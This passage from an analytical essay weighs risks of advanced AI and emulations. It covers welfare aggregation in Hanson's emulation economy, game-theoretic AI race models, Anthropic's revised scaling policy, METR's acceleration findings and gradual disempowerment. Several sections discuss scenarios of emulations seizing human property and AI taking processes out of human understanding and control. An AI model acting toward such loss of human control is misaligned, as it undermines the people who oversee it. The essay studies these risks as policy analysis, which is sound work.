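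Caplan answered that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, worked under the threat of death and built a bomb quickly. That example is weak evidence, because American scientists had already built one without such a threat. But Hanson's evidence is also limited, because it comes from a world in which no employer can copy a worker, test some copies until they break and keep the rest from leaving.

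Hanson challenged Caplan to check a random sample of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan judged 80% of it wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted the same verdicts again and got 63%. He also found that half of the disagreements came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots, and that the figure would be 31% without those disagreements. He asked Caplan for studies showing that robot-like workers are the most productive, and said he had searched the research himself and found none.

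Alexander worries instead that employers could make robot-like people rather than having to find them. Hanson allows for small adjustments to emulated minds, but Alexander imagines stimulants that act on one part of the brain, with no body to harm, and employers who control the part that produces pleasure. Workers might then never think, or want to think, about anything except the task. He sees almost no interesting difference between this world and an economy of machines that trade only with one another.

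In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that much of human nature is useful at work. Breaks raise productivity, a wandering mind may notice a hidden problem, and love and sex can help maintain relationships. He also thinks Alexander undervalues work itself, although many of the people society most admires are workaholics.

This reply is persuasive about the first emulations, which nobody would yet know how to redesign. It is less reassuring about later ones, and Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances. One reader replied that if a modified emulation could do the same work with 10% less computing power, its copies would take over a whole industry. That advantage is very large when wages are already close to the cost of running an emulation.

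### Total and average welfare

Applying expected utility to this future requires giving it a single value, but the formula includes no rule for combining the welfare of many individuals. The two simplest methods are to add up their welfare or average it. The numbers in the table are invented, and a welfare of 0 means a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
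|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 10 | 100 billion | 10 |
| 1 trillion emulations at 1 | 1,000 billion | 1 |
| 1 trillion emulations at −0.1 | −100 billion | −0.1 |
| 10 billion people at 10 and 1 trillion emulations at 1 | 1,100 billion | about 1.1 |

On the total view, the population with the larger sum of welfare is better, so a trillion emulations with a welfare of 1 each are ten times as good as 10 billion people at 10. On the average view, they are a tenth as good. A small error about each emulation's welfare has a large effect on the total, because it is multiplied by a trillion. If each emulation's welfare is -0.1 instead of 1, the gain of 900 billion over the human population becomes a loss of 200 billion.

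The total view implies that, however well off a population is, a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to this implication and called it the repugnant conclusion. For example, 200 trillion lives at 0.001 total 200 billion, twice the total for the 10 billion people at 10. Many philosophers regard the repugnant conclusion as a strong reason to reject the total view, while others accept the conclusion and distrust the intuition against it.

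Hanson's world might not be an example of the repugnant conclusion. Low wages make human lives miserable largely through hunger, illness and insecurity, and an emulation could be poor without being hungry or ill. If each emulation had a welfare of 8, the trillion emulations would have a total welfare of 8,000 billion and an average not far below that of the 10 billion people.

The average view also has odd implications. In the last row of the table, the humans are as well off as before and a trillion others have lives worth living, yet the average falls from 10 to about 1.1, so on this view creating the others is a great loss. If everyone's welfare were −10, adding people at −5 would count as an improvement because it would raise the average.

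A compromise is to subtract a critical level from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If the level is 2, a life at 1 counts as −1, so the trillion emulations make things worse. But a life at −1 then counts as −3, so creating four people at 1, whose lives are worth living, would be worse than creating one person at −1, whose life is worth avoiding. The critical level avoids one unwelcome conclusion but leads to another, as a catastrophe threshold does.

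The choice of view also affects policy. Suppose emulations have a welfare of 1 when they earn their running cost and 3 when they earn twice as much. The minimum wage in the earlier example would then replace 10,000 workers with a welfare of 1 with 2,500 workers with a welfare of 3. That raises average welfare from 1 to 3 but lowers the total from 10,000 to 7,500.

Short-lived copies make it difficult even to add up welfare. If every copy counts as one life, a copy that exists for a day has the same weight in an average as a person who lives for 80 years. Counting hours of experience seems more sensible, but the result may conflict with what the emulations remember. In Alexander's example, suppose a day of holiday is worth 5 and a day of work is worth −1. One original on holiday and a thousand copies at work have a combined welfare of −995 a day, although each copy starts work remembering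 only holidays.

### Which outcome is the harm?

A risk analysis must specify the harm before estimating its probability. Here the harm could be low wages, the loss of human control or the absence of consciousness. The next table applies each choice to four versions of the emulation economy, again with invented probabilities.

| Version of the economy | Probability | Low wages | Loss of human control | Absence of consciousness |
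|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious, contented workers; humans rich and in control | 40% | Harm | – | – |
| Conscious workers under threat of pain; humans rich and in control | 20% | Harm | – | – |
| Conscious workers who seize human property | 10% | Harm | Harm | – |
| Unconscious workers; humans rich and in control | 30% | Harm | – | Harm |
| **Probability of harm** | | **100%** | **10%** | **30%** |

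If the highest tolerable probability of harm is 20%, the analyst should permit this economy when the harm considered is loss of control, but oppose it when the harm is low wages or absence of consciousness.

The case for treating low wages as the harm depends on what the workers' lives are compared with. Hanson observes that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived at subsistence. Caplan replies that this would hardly comfort a middle-class parent whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage. The parent is comparing the child's life with a better one the child might have had. Most emulations would have no such alternative, because nobody would have created them if wages were higher.

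The probability of losing control is especially uncertain because emulations would live so fast. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. If 100 generations pass in one human year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the chance per generation is 0.05%, the total falls to about 5%. Hanson hopes that emulations would respect human property because their own retirees would depend on the same laws. After debating Hanson, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

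If the harm is that emulations lack consciousness, the verdict again depends on the baseline. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and says that if they were not, their slavery would be "a great outcome", because humans would be safe and extremely rich and the emulations would feel no pain. But the same world would be the kind of disaster Bostrom described if it were measured against humanity's potential.

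None of the three choices distinguishes contented workers from workers under threat of pain. To do that, an analyst would have to add suffering to the list, and trying to reduce one harm could then increase another. Caplan argues in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, that humans would stay in charge of docile emulations but that human-like ones would probably turn against humans. An analyst who counted only the loss of control would therefore recommend the most docile workers available, which are also the easiest to abuse.

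Expected utility also takes suffering into account, but treats it differently. Suppose the trillion emulations would either all have a welfare of 1 or all have a welfare of −1. Someone who maximises expected total welfare would replace the 10 billion people with emulations if the chance of the good result were above 55%. A risk analyst who counted a trillion miserable lives as a catastrophe would refuse, because the chance of that catastrophe could be almost 45%.

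### Workers who like their work

Many people today would hate to live as emulations do in Hanson's book, but the emulations might not. Employers would copy people who already enjoyed long hours, much as people adapted to farming partly because those it suited left more descendants. How we judge this future could therefore depend on whether we count the preferences of people today or those of the emulations.

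Alexander concedes that a world whose inhabitants are really happy to work 18 hours a day is hard to object to on utilitarian grounds. He objects anyway, because he thinks people may defend their own values even if those values are provincial and arbitrary. He also criticises people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value. In his view, they usually imagine descendants slightly more progressive than themselves, and get angry if anyone describes future values they would find abhorrent.

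The emulations' approval cannot be enough on its own to justify their working arrangements, because an employer who controlled a worker's feelings of pleasure could make the worker approve of anything. But ignoring the emulations' preferences would mean telling a trillion minds that their lives are bad because other people would not enjoy them.

It matters how a worker came to like the work. A copy of a surgeon who has always loved surgery enjoys it as much on its own account as the surgeon did. If an employer adjusts a reluctant worker until the reluctance disappears, the new enjoyment may be real, but it is poor evidence that the change was good for the worker. Cultural pressure is harder to classify. A comment under the review in Computational Complexity (2016) suggests that such pressure can lead people to find ways to be content with what their culture requires of them.

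Employers would also have little reason to care whether a worker was happy if the work was good. Assadi lists several traits that could make digital minds better at their jobs, including more joy in the work and more fear of doing it badly. Either trait could produce a diligent worker who never asked to leave, so an observer could not tell from the diligence which one selection had favoured.

### What evidence could settle

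Copying would make some questions about welfare easier to study. Researchers could offer a thousand copies of the same worker free hardware for life and see how many kept working. If nearly all did, they would not be working out of need, though they might still be working out of fear or an implanted desire. Researchers could then compare them with copies nobody had adjusted.

Consciousness would be harder to test. An emulation acts as the original person would, so it would say it was conscious whether or not it was. A reader of Caplan's post asked which part of the brain an engineer would have to leave out to get human performance without consciousness. Nobody has an answer, but the question does not prove an emulation would be conscious. In another comment on the Computational Complexity review, a reader doubts that anyone will ever learn more about consciousness unless it involves new physics.

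Proof that emulations were not conscious would end the debate about their pain and overwork. It would also mean that they had no welfare to count in total welfare, so the case for creating them would depend on what they did for humans. There would still be an ethical question about whether it would be a tragedy to use so many resources without creating any worthwhile lives.

If emulations were conscious and researchers could measure their welfare, the result might settle the choice between 10 billion people with an average welfare of 10 and a trillion emulations. If the emulations' average welfare were below 0.1, both their total and their average would be lower than the people's, and if it were above 10, both would be higher. Between 0.1 and 10, the total view favours the emulations and the average view favours the people, and researchers could not settle which view is right by measuring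 welfare further. They also could not learn from these measurements how much an emulation's contentment should count when an employer chose or altered the emulation's mind to produce it.

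## AI developers racing one another

Emulations and interstellar colonists are hypothetical, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems already compete with one another. Dario Amodei, the head of one of these companies, Anthropic, has called for the whole industry to slow down. In a small mathematical model, developers who each act rationally can still cause a disaster that all of them wanted to avoid. Anthropic has also had to consider in practice whether a limit on risk should hold when rivals ignore it.

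### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

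A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, the least capable team can drop all precautions and beat the most capable team when that team takes full precautions, but this hardly ever works if µ is 10.

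Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. Lowering safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/µ, and each extra win is worth e × s. But it also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The two effects balance when

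s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity makes full safety the equilibrium, while halving µ instead raises the chance of disaster to 75%.

Full safety is unstable in the 50% case even though both teams would prefer it. If both choose s = 1, each has an even chance of winning and an expected utility of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.82 wins two races in three, raising its expected utility to 0.54 and lowering its rival's to 0.33. The rival's best response is to cut further, to about 0.70. The cuts continue until both teams reach 0.5, where each has an expected utility of 0.25. Each cut is sensible for the team making it, but together the cuts leave both teams worse off, as happened to the ten firms that each adopted a harmful practice.

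### What the teams know about one another

The danger changes if teams know their capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability can take precautions if it is strong, but has to take risks if it is weak. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If every team has full information, the most capable team wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. To catch up, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for an expected utility of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3, so it gains nothing by catching up. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it.

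The table applies these formulas to two teams.

| µ | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because teams that discover they are weak, or only just ahead, have the strongest reasons to cut corners. Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on the other numbers. With enmity at 0.5, openness is safer when µ is 1, and secrecy is safer when µ is 2.

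More teams usually mean more danger. If µ (the importance of capability) and e (the enmity between teams) are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

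Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Their percentages depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that every precaution slows development. Developers would not be as tempted to skip a precaution that also made their AI more useful.

### Whose expected utility?

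Every team in this model maximises expected utility, so the danger comes from what each team counts as valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the difference in a formula. If S is the expected level of safety, each team's expected payoff is

S/n + (1 − e) × S × (n − 1)/n

The first term is the chance that the team wins safely, and the second is the value it places on a safe win by another team. With two teams and e at 1, each team's payoff is half of S. An impartial judge would value a safe win at 1 whichever team achieved it, so the impartial expected utility is S. That judge would choose full safety for both teams, which would raise S from 0.5 to 1. If e were 0, each team's payoff would also equal S, and the teams would choose full safety without being told to.

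But an impartial person may control only one team. Suppose that µ is 1, nobody's capability is known, and the other team will keep its safety at 0.5 whatever happens. If the impartial team drops out, the chance of disaster is 50%. If it stays in and takes every precaution, it wins one race in eight and the chance of disaster falls to 44%. If it lowers its own safety to 0.83, it wins 22% of the time and the chance of disaster falls to 43%. So even a developer that does not care who wins can have a reason to accept some risk from its own AI. The reason is weak here, because lowering safety reduces the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, and that benefit depends on being right about the rival.

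The results change greatly if the rival responds. Against an impartial team that takes every precaution, a rival with an enmity of 1 does best with a safety level of 0.82, and the chance of disaster is only 12%. A careful competitor makes its rival more careful, because the rival can win without cutting safety as much.

Dropping out would be even better, because a team with no rivals would choose full safety. With three equally hostile teams, one departure lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%. The common worry that a careful developer who stops will hand the race to careless ones therefore holds only if the others' safety does not depend on how much competition they face, or if they are less careful than that developer for reasons unrelated to competition.

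### When restraint could last

In more recent models, racing and restraint can both be stable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, analyses a game for two developers. If both always develop safely, each earns 59. If both always develop unsafely, each expects 68 × (1 − p), where p is the risk that unsafe development ends in disaster. If only one develops unsafely, it expects 121.6 × (1 − p) and the other earns 5.4.

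When p is below about 51%, unsafe development is the only equilibrium, and when p is above 92%, safe development is. In between, each developer should do whatever it expects the other to do. Both are better off if both develop safely whenever p is more than about 13%, so between 13% and 51%, competition leaves both worse off than they could have been. An impartial judge would probably prefer safety at even lower values of p, since these payoffs leave out any harm to people outside the two companies.

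*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result with two firms that choose their development speed continuously. The danger grows as the leading system moves further beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and slowing down are equilibria. Faster safety research favours slowing down, but in one version of the model it never removes the racing equilibrium, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. Selfish firms could keep to a slower pace in these conditions, but each would need a reason to expect the other to do the same.

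### Anthropic's limit before and after February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The older versions of the policy defined dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that these safeguards were meant to keep risk at an acceptable level and that Anthropic had committed to pausing. The company's summary of the October 2024 version describes a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

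Anthropic replaced this approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It explained that the old policy had limited the risk from its own models "without regard to" what other developers did, but society cares about the total risk. It argued that if one company paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

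Press accounts summarised the change as an end to the promise to pause unless Anthropic had a significant lead. The policy itself contains two commitments to delay, both for "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Anthropic's situation | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Pause without adequate safeguards | Delay as needed while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
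| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Pause without adequate safeguards | Delay until Anthropic matches their level of safety |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | Pause without adequate safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row matters most because it describes an ordinary race. Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop, but it has since softened the wording. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July text, states that the company would "strongly consider" doing so.

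People disagree about how firm the old obligation was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who took "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise. A commenter in the discussion of version 3 replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start, and that changing from an unconditional one was massive. The commenter's distinction seems right, because a company can use an exception already in its rule without the public explanation that rewriting the rule would require.

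Version 3.0 adds requirements for cases where Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals would create the risk anyway. The company must then compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe its efforts to promote regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. These requirements make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they do not set a level of risk at which the company must stop.

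### Fixed limits and marginal effects

The argument for version 3.0 is about marginal effect, meaning how much one developer's choice changes the total risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 18% if a careful developer stays in the race and 20% if it stops, because its safety research would end. If nothing else changes, staying has the higher expected utility. A fixed risk limit of 5% would require the developer to stop, which would make everyone less safe. Kaplan and Garrick would probably favour staying here, since they thought the acceptable risk was whatever came with the best available option.

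Suppose five AI companies can each build a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the total risk is 20% whether one of them builds it or all five do. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would not reduce the risk, so each continues. If all five stopped, the risk would be zero. Judged by its marginal effect, no company's decision to continue does any harm, even though the five decisions together create all of the risk.

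Critics also object that a safety limit fails when it is most needed if developers may drop it whenever rivals are close. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the loss of unilateral commitments in a list of criticisms that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A developer with no close rivals can take its time, so it has little reason to break a safety limit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a purely self-interested leader already takes more precautions when its lead is larger. A promise to delay only while the lead is significant may therefore require little more than the leader would have done anyway.

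Even if every company adopted version 3.0's commitments, they could help to preserve restraint but could not start it. Companies that could all demonstrate strong safety would have to maintain it, but if all were careless, none would have a duty to change, because none would have the required evidence about the others.

Whether an unconditional limit is better depends on how others respond. If rivals will stay careless whatever anyone does, a careful developer's departure raises the chance of disaster, from 44% to 50% in the earlier example. But if a public stop would encourage rivals to slow down or persuade a government to act, the same departure could lower the risk. When Anthropic published version 3.0, it said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so neither side had a real case to cite.

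A rule can also combine the two approaches. The Health and Safety Executive's scheme, for example, lets operators weigh costs only below an unacceptable level of risk. An AI developer could likewise consider its marginal effect up to some ceiling on total risk, and stop above that whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 has no such ceiling. Setting one would involve the same difficulty as setting a catastrophe threshold, but it would at least prevent competitors from justifying unlimited risk by pointing at one another.

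### A threshold that is hard to measure

A firm limit also needs a measurable trigger. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under version 3.4, models meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

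In November, the non-profit evaluator METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that scores on a capability index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

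Anthropic soon changed its own assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. It also admitted in its filings that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only after it had happened. A limit based on observed results could therefore take effect too late, but one based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check.

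Outsiders have little evidence to check. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drove the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster.

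Armstrong and colleagues found that teams may take more risks when they know how close the race is, which is a reason for secrecy. But an agreement to slow down requires openness. Scientific American reported Anthropic's view that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. A possible compromise is to let independent evaluators see everything but publish only some of it, provided that rivals trust them.

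### The call to slow down together

Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he summarises the proposal as three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

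The second essay, published in November, proposes legislation including speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If each model had to wait before helping to build the next, a 14-day rule would allow up to 26 generations a year and a 60-day rule up to six. The shorter wait might prevent extreme acceleration, but it would do little to slow a company that produced a new model every month or two.

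Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back the full internal deployment of another. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay in training, which gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The policy's commitments about competitors did not clearly require either step. Anthropic has therefore still slowed down on its own after giving up the old pledge, at least for a few weeks. It is unknown whether it would do so for a year if a careless rival were about to overtake it.

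Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. In the example of a single impartial team, the team's caution made a hostile rival more careful, which gives this hope some support. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

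In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate", so racing towards them is not worthwhile. He also wants Amodei to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would separate two easily confused objections to pausing. Someone who would accept a universal pause but not a unilateral one objects because of what rivals would do, while someone who would reject even a universal pause thinks the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger, a judgement no treaty could change.

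### Losing influence without an accident

Anthropic's thresholds cover weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The company says its policy is not meant to address every risk. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a danger that could fall outside such a list because it need not involve an attack, sabotage or a sudden loss of control.

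"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, people lose the influence they had because they were needed. Competition makes this hard to resist, since a company or state that keeps slower human decision-makers may fall behind. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in another, for example when companies use profits from AI to influence laws. Humans could permanently lose control in this way even if no AI ever tried to seize power, which would be a case of value erosion.

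Suppose human influence over important decisions falls by 3% a year, and an analyst records an incident only when it falls by 10% or more in a single year. After 50 years the analyst has recorded no incidents, but only 22% of the original influence remains. The analyst misses the loss by comparing each year only with the one before. Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk allows for gradual scenarios, so the analyst could add one to the list and measure the loss against a fixed baseline. Finding a good measure of influence is harder, because people may still sign every decision after they have stopped understanding the reasons for it.

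Anthropic raises a small-scale version of this concern in its filing. Zinner quotes its warning that, as Claude speeds up the company's work, some processes may become difficult for any group of humans to understand and control. METR found that human researchers still directed the work, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that such a failure was plausible if developers could make each AI follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He was more worried that a small group would use AI to seize power. His objection is strong where people would lose influence without noticing, since a loyal and capable AI could warn them, but weaker where they understand the problem and cannot solve it alone. A loyal AI advising any one of the ten firms in the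 earlier example would still have to recommend the harmful practice, unless it could help all ten reach an agreement.

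## The rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. Bostrom offered it as, at best, "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". A gradual loss of human influence would count as an existential catastrophe only if it permanently and drastically reduced humanity's potential, so a smaller loss would not count, even if it lasted forever.

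### A shortcut to expected utility

Maxipok is structured like a risk analysis with a catastrophe threshold, but its justification comes from expected utility. A safety regulator sets a limit because some risks are intolerable, whereas Bostrom thought that utilitarians could simplify "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk". Philip Trammell questions that simplification in *Which World Gets Saved*.

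Trammell quotes Bostrom's calculation that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, is worth at least 100 million lives. This implies that the future contains at least 10¹⁶ lives. Hardly any project that helps only people alive today could do as much good. But making each of those future lives better by one part in 100 million would be worth about as much as the reduction in risk. The size of the future is therefore a reason to care about the long run, but it doesn't by itself show that only catastrophes matter.

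Minimising the probability of catastrophe amounts to scoring every outcome either 0 or 1, as in Arzac's analysis. Maxipok is therefore a good shortcut if almost every likely future has a value close to one of two numbers.

### Safer futures or better ones

Assadi and the philosopher William MacAskill reject maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They split the gain from any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with catastrophe scored at 0. If P₀ and K₀ are the values without the action, and P₁ and K₁ the values with it, then

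Gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Anyone who follows maxipok ranks actions by existential impact alone.

Suppose there is an 80% chance of an acceptable future, acceptable futures are worth on average 30% as much as the best one, and unacceptable futures are worth nothing. The expected value is then 24% of the best future's value. Raising the chance to 81% adds 0.3 percentage points to the expected value, while raising the average to 33% adds 2.4. The chance would have to rise to 88% to add as much.

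Which project is better still depends on cost and feasibility. People may know how to raise safety by one percentage point but not how to improve the whole future by three points. If an attempt to improve the future has a 10% chance of success and otherwise changes nothing, it adds only 0.24 in expectation, less than the 0.3 from safety. At equal cost, it would need a 12.5% chance of success to match the safety project.

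The example also depends on how value is distributed among the futures that average 30. If every acceptable future is worth about 30, someone who follows maxipok misses most of the opportunity. But the average would also be 30 if three in ten of these futures were worth 100 and the rest were worth nothing. The worthless futures would then count as existential catastrophes too, so the true chance of an acceptable outcome would be 24%. Raising the average to 33 would mean raising that chance to 26.4%, which maxipok also favours. Following maxipok and maximising expected utility lead to different choices when futures of middling value are likely.

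Following maxipok could then do harm. In Assadi and MacAskill's example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% by making it more authoritarian and less diverse. If a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government, because a world worth 95 is clearly acceptable. Maximising expected utility would favour it only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

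### The two-cluster assumption

Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk was most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Assadi and MacAskill turn this into an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures form one cluster of near-zero value and another of very high value, with little probability in between, and no action can move the future outside the two clusters.

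They also define maxipok precisely, as requiring that in the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can shift probability between the clusters and differences within a cluster are comparatively small.

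Futures might avoid middling values because, as Bostrom suggested, many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%. Assadi and MacAskill reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments to keep the same preferences, so the resulting world could have almost any value.

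Wealth might still lead people to do more good. Suppose a person gets ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on personal comfort, and 0.001 × y from spending y on moral causes. They get the most satisfaction by spending the first 1,000 on comfort and the rest on moral causes. The share they give to moral causes therefore rises from nothing if they have 1,000 to 99.9% if they have a million. A very rich civilisation could likewise spend almost all its resources on moral causes, even if its moral motives were weak.

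Assadi and MacAskill point out that some selfish desires do not fade with wealth. People might want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Many might also want to be the richest person alive. One person with this desire would stop once they were the richest, but many people with it could compete without limit. Moral motives can also be mistaken, so the 99.9% might go to endless temples for someone's god.

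Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach. A future might have 100 billion people alive at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, with no war, environmental destruction or unnecessary suffering. Assadi and MacAskill admit that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no better future would justify giving this one up for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction. If the value of w such utopias is 100 × tanh(w), a function that rises quickly and then levels off at 100, one utopia is worth 76, two are worth 96 and three are worth 99.5. Nearly every large and happy future would then be close to the maximum.

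The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, yet high enough that the present world has not already done so. Oddly, if the limit applies to all the value in the universe, the best action today depends on how happy ancient societies were and how many aliens exist. If there are a great many aliens, humans can change the total only slightly. A short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so someone who believed in the limit would act much like someone who did not. Assadi and MacAskill also find it very implausible that badness has a limit, so bad futures could still vary enormously.

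The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all others, so a civilisation either devotes itself to that use or achieves almost nothing by comparison. Assadi and MacAskill warn against inferring this from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost none of those arrangements are cars either, yet General Motors produces cars. The best use has to be compared with what future people are likely to do. Assadi and MacAskill's precise version of the claim requires ordinary good uses to be, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the best one.

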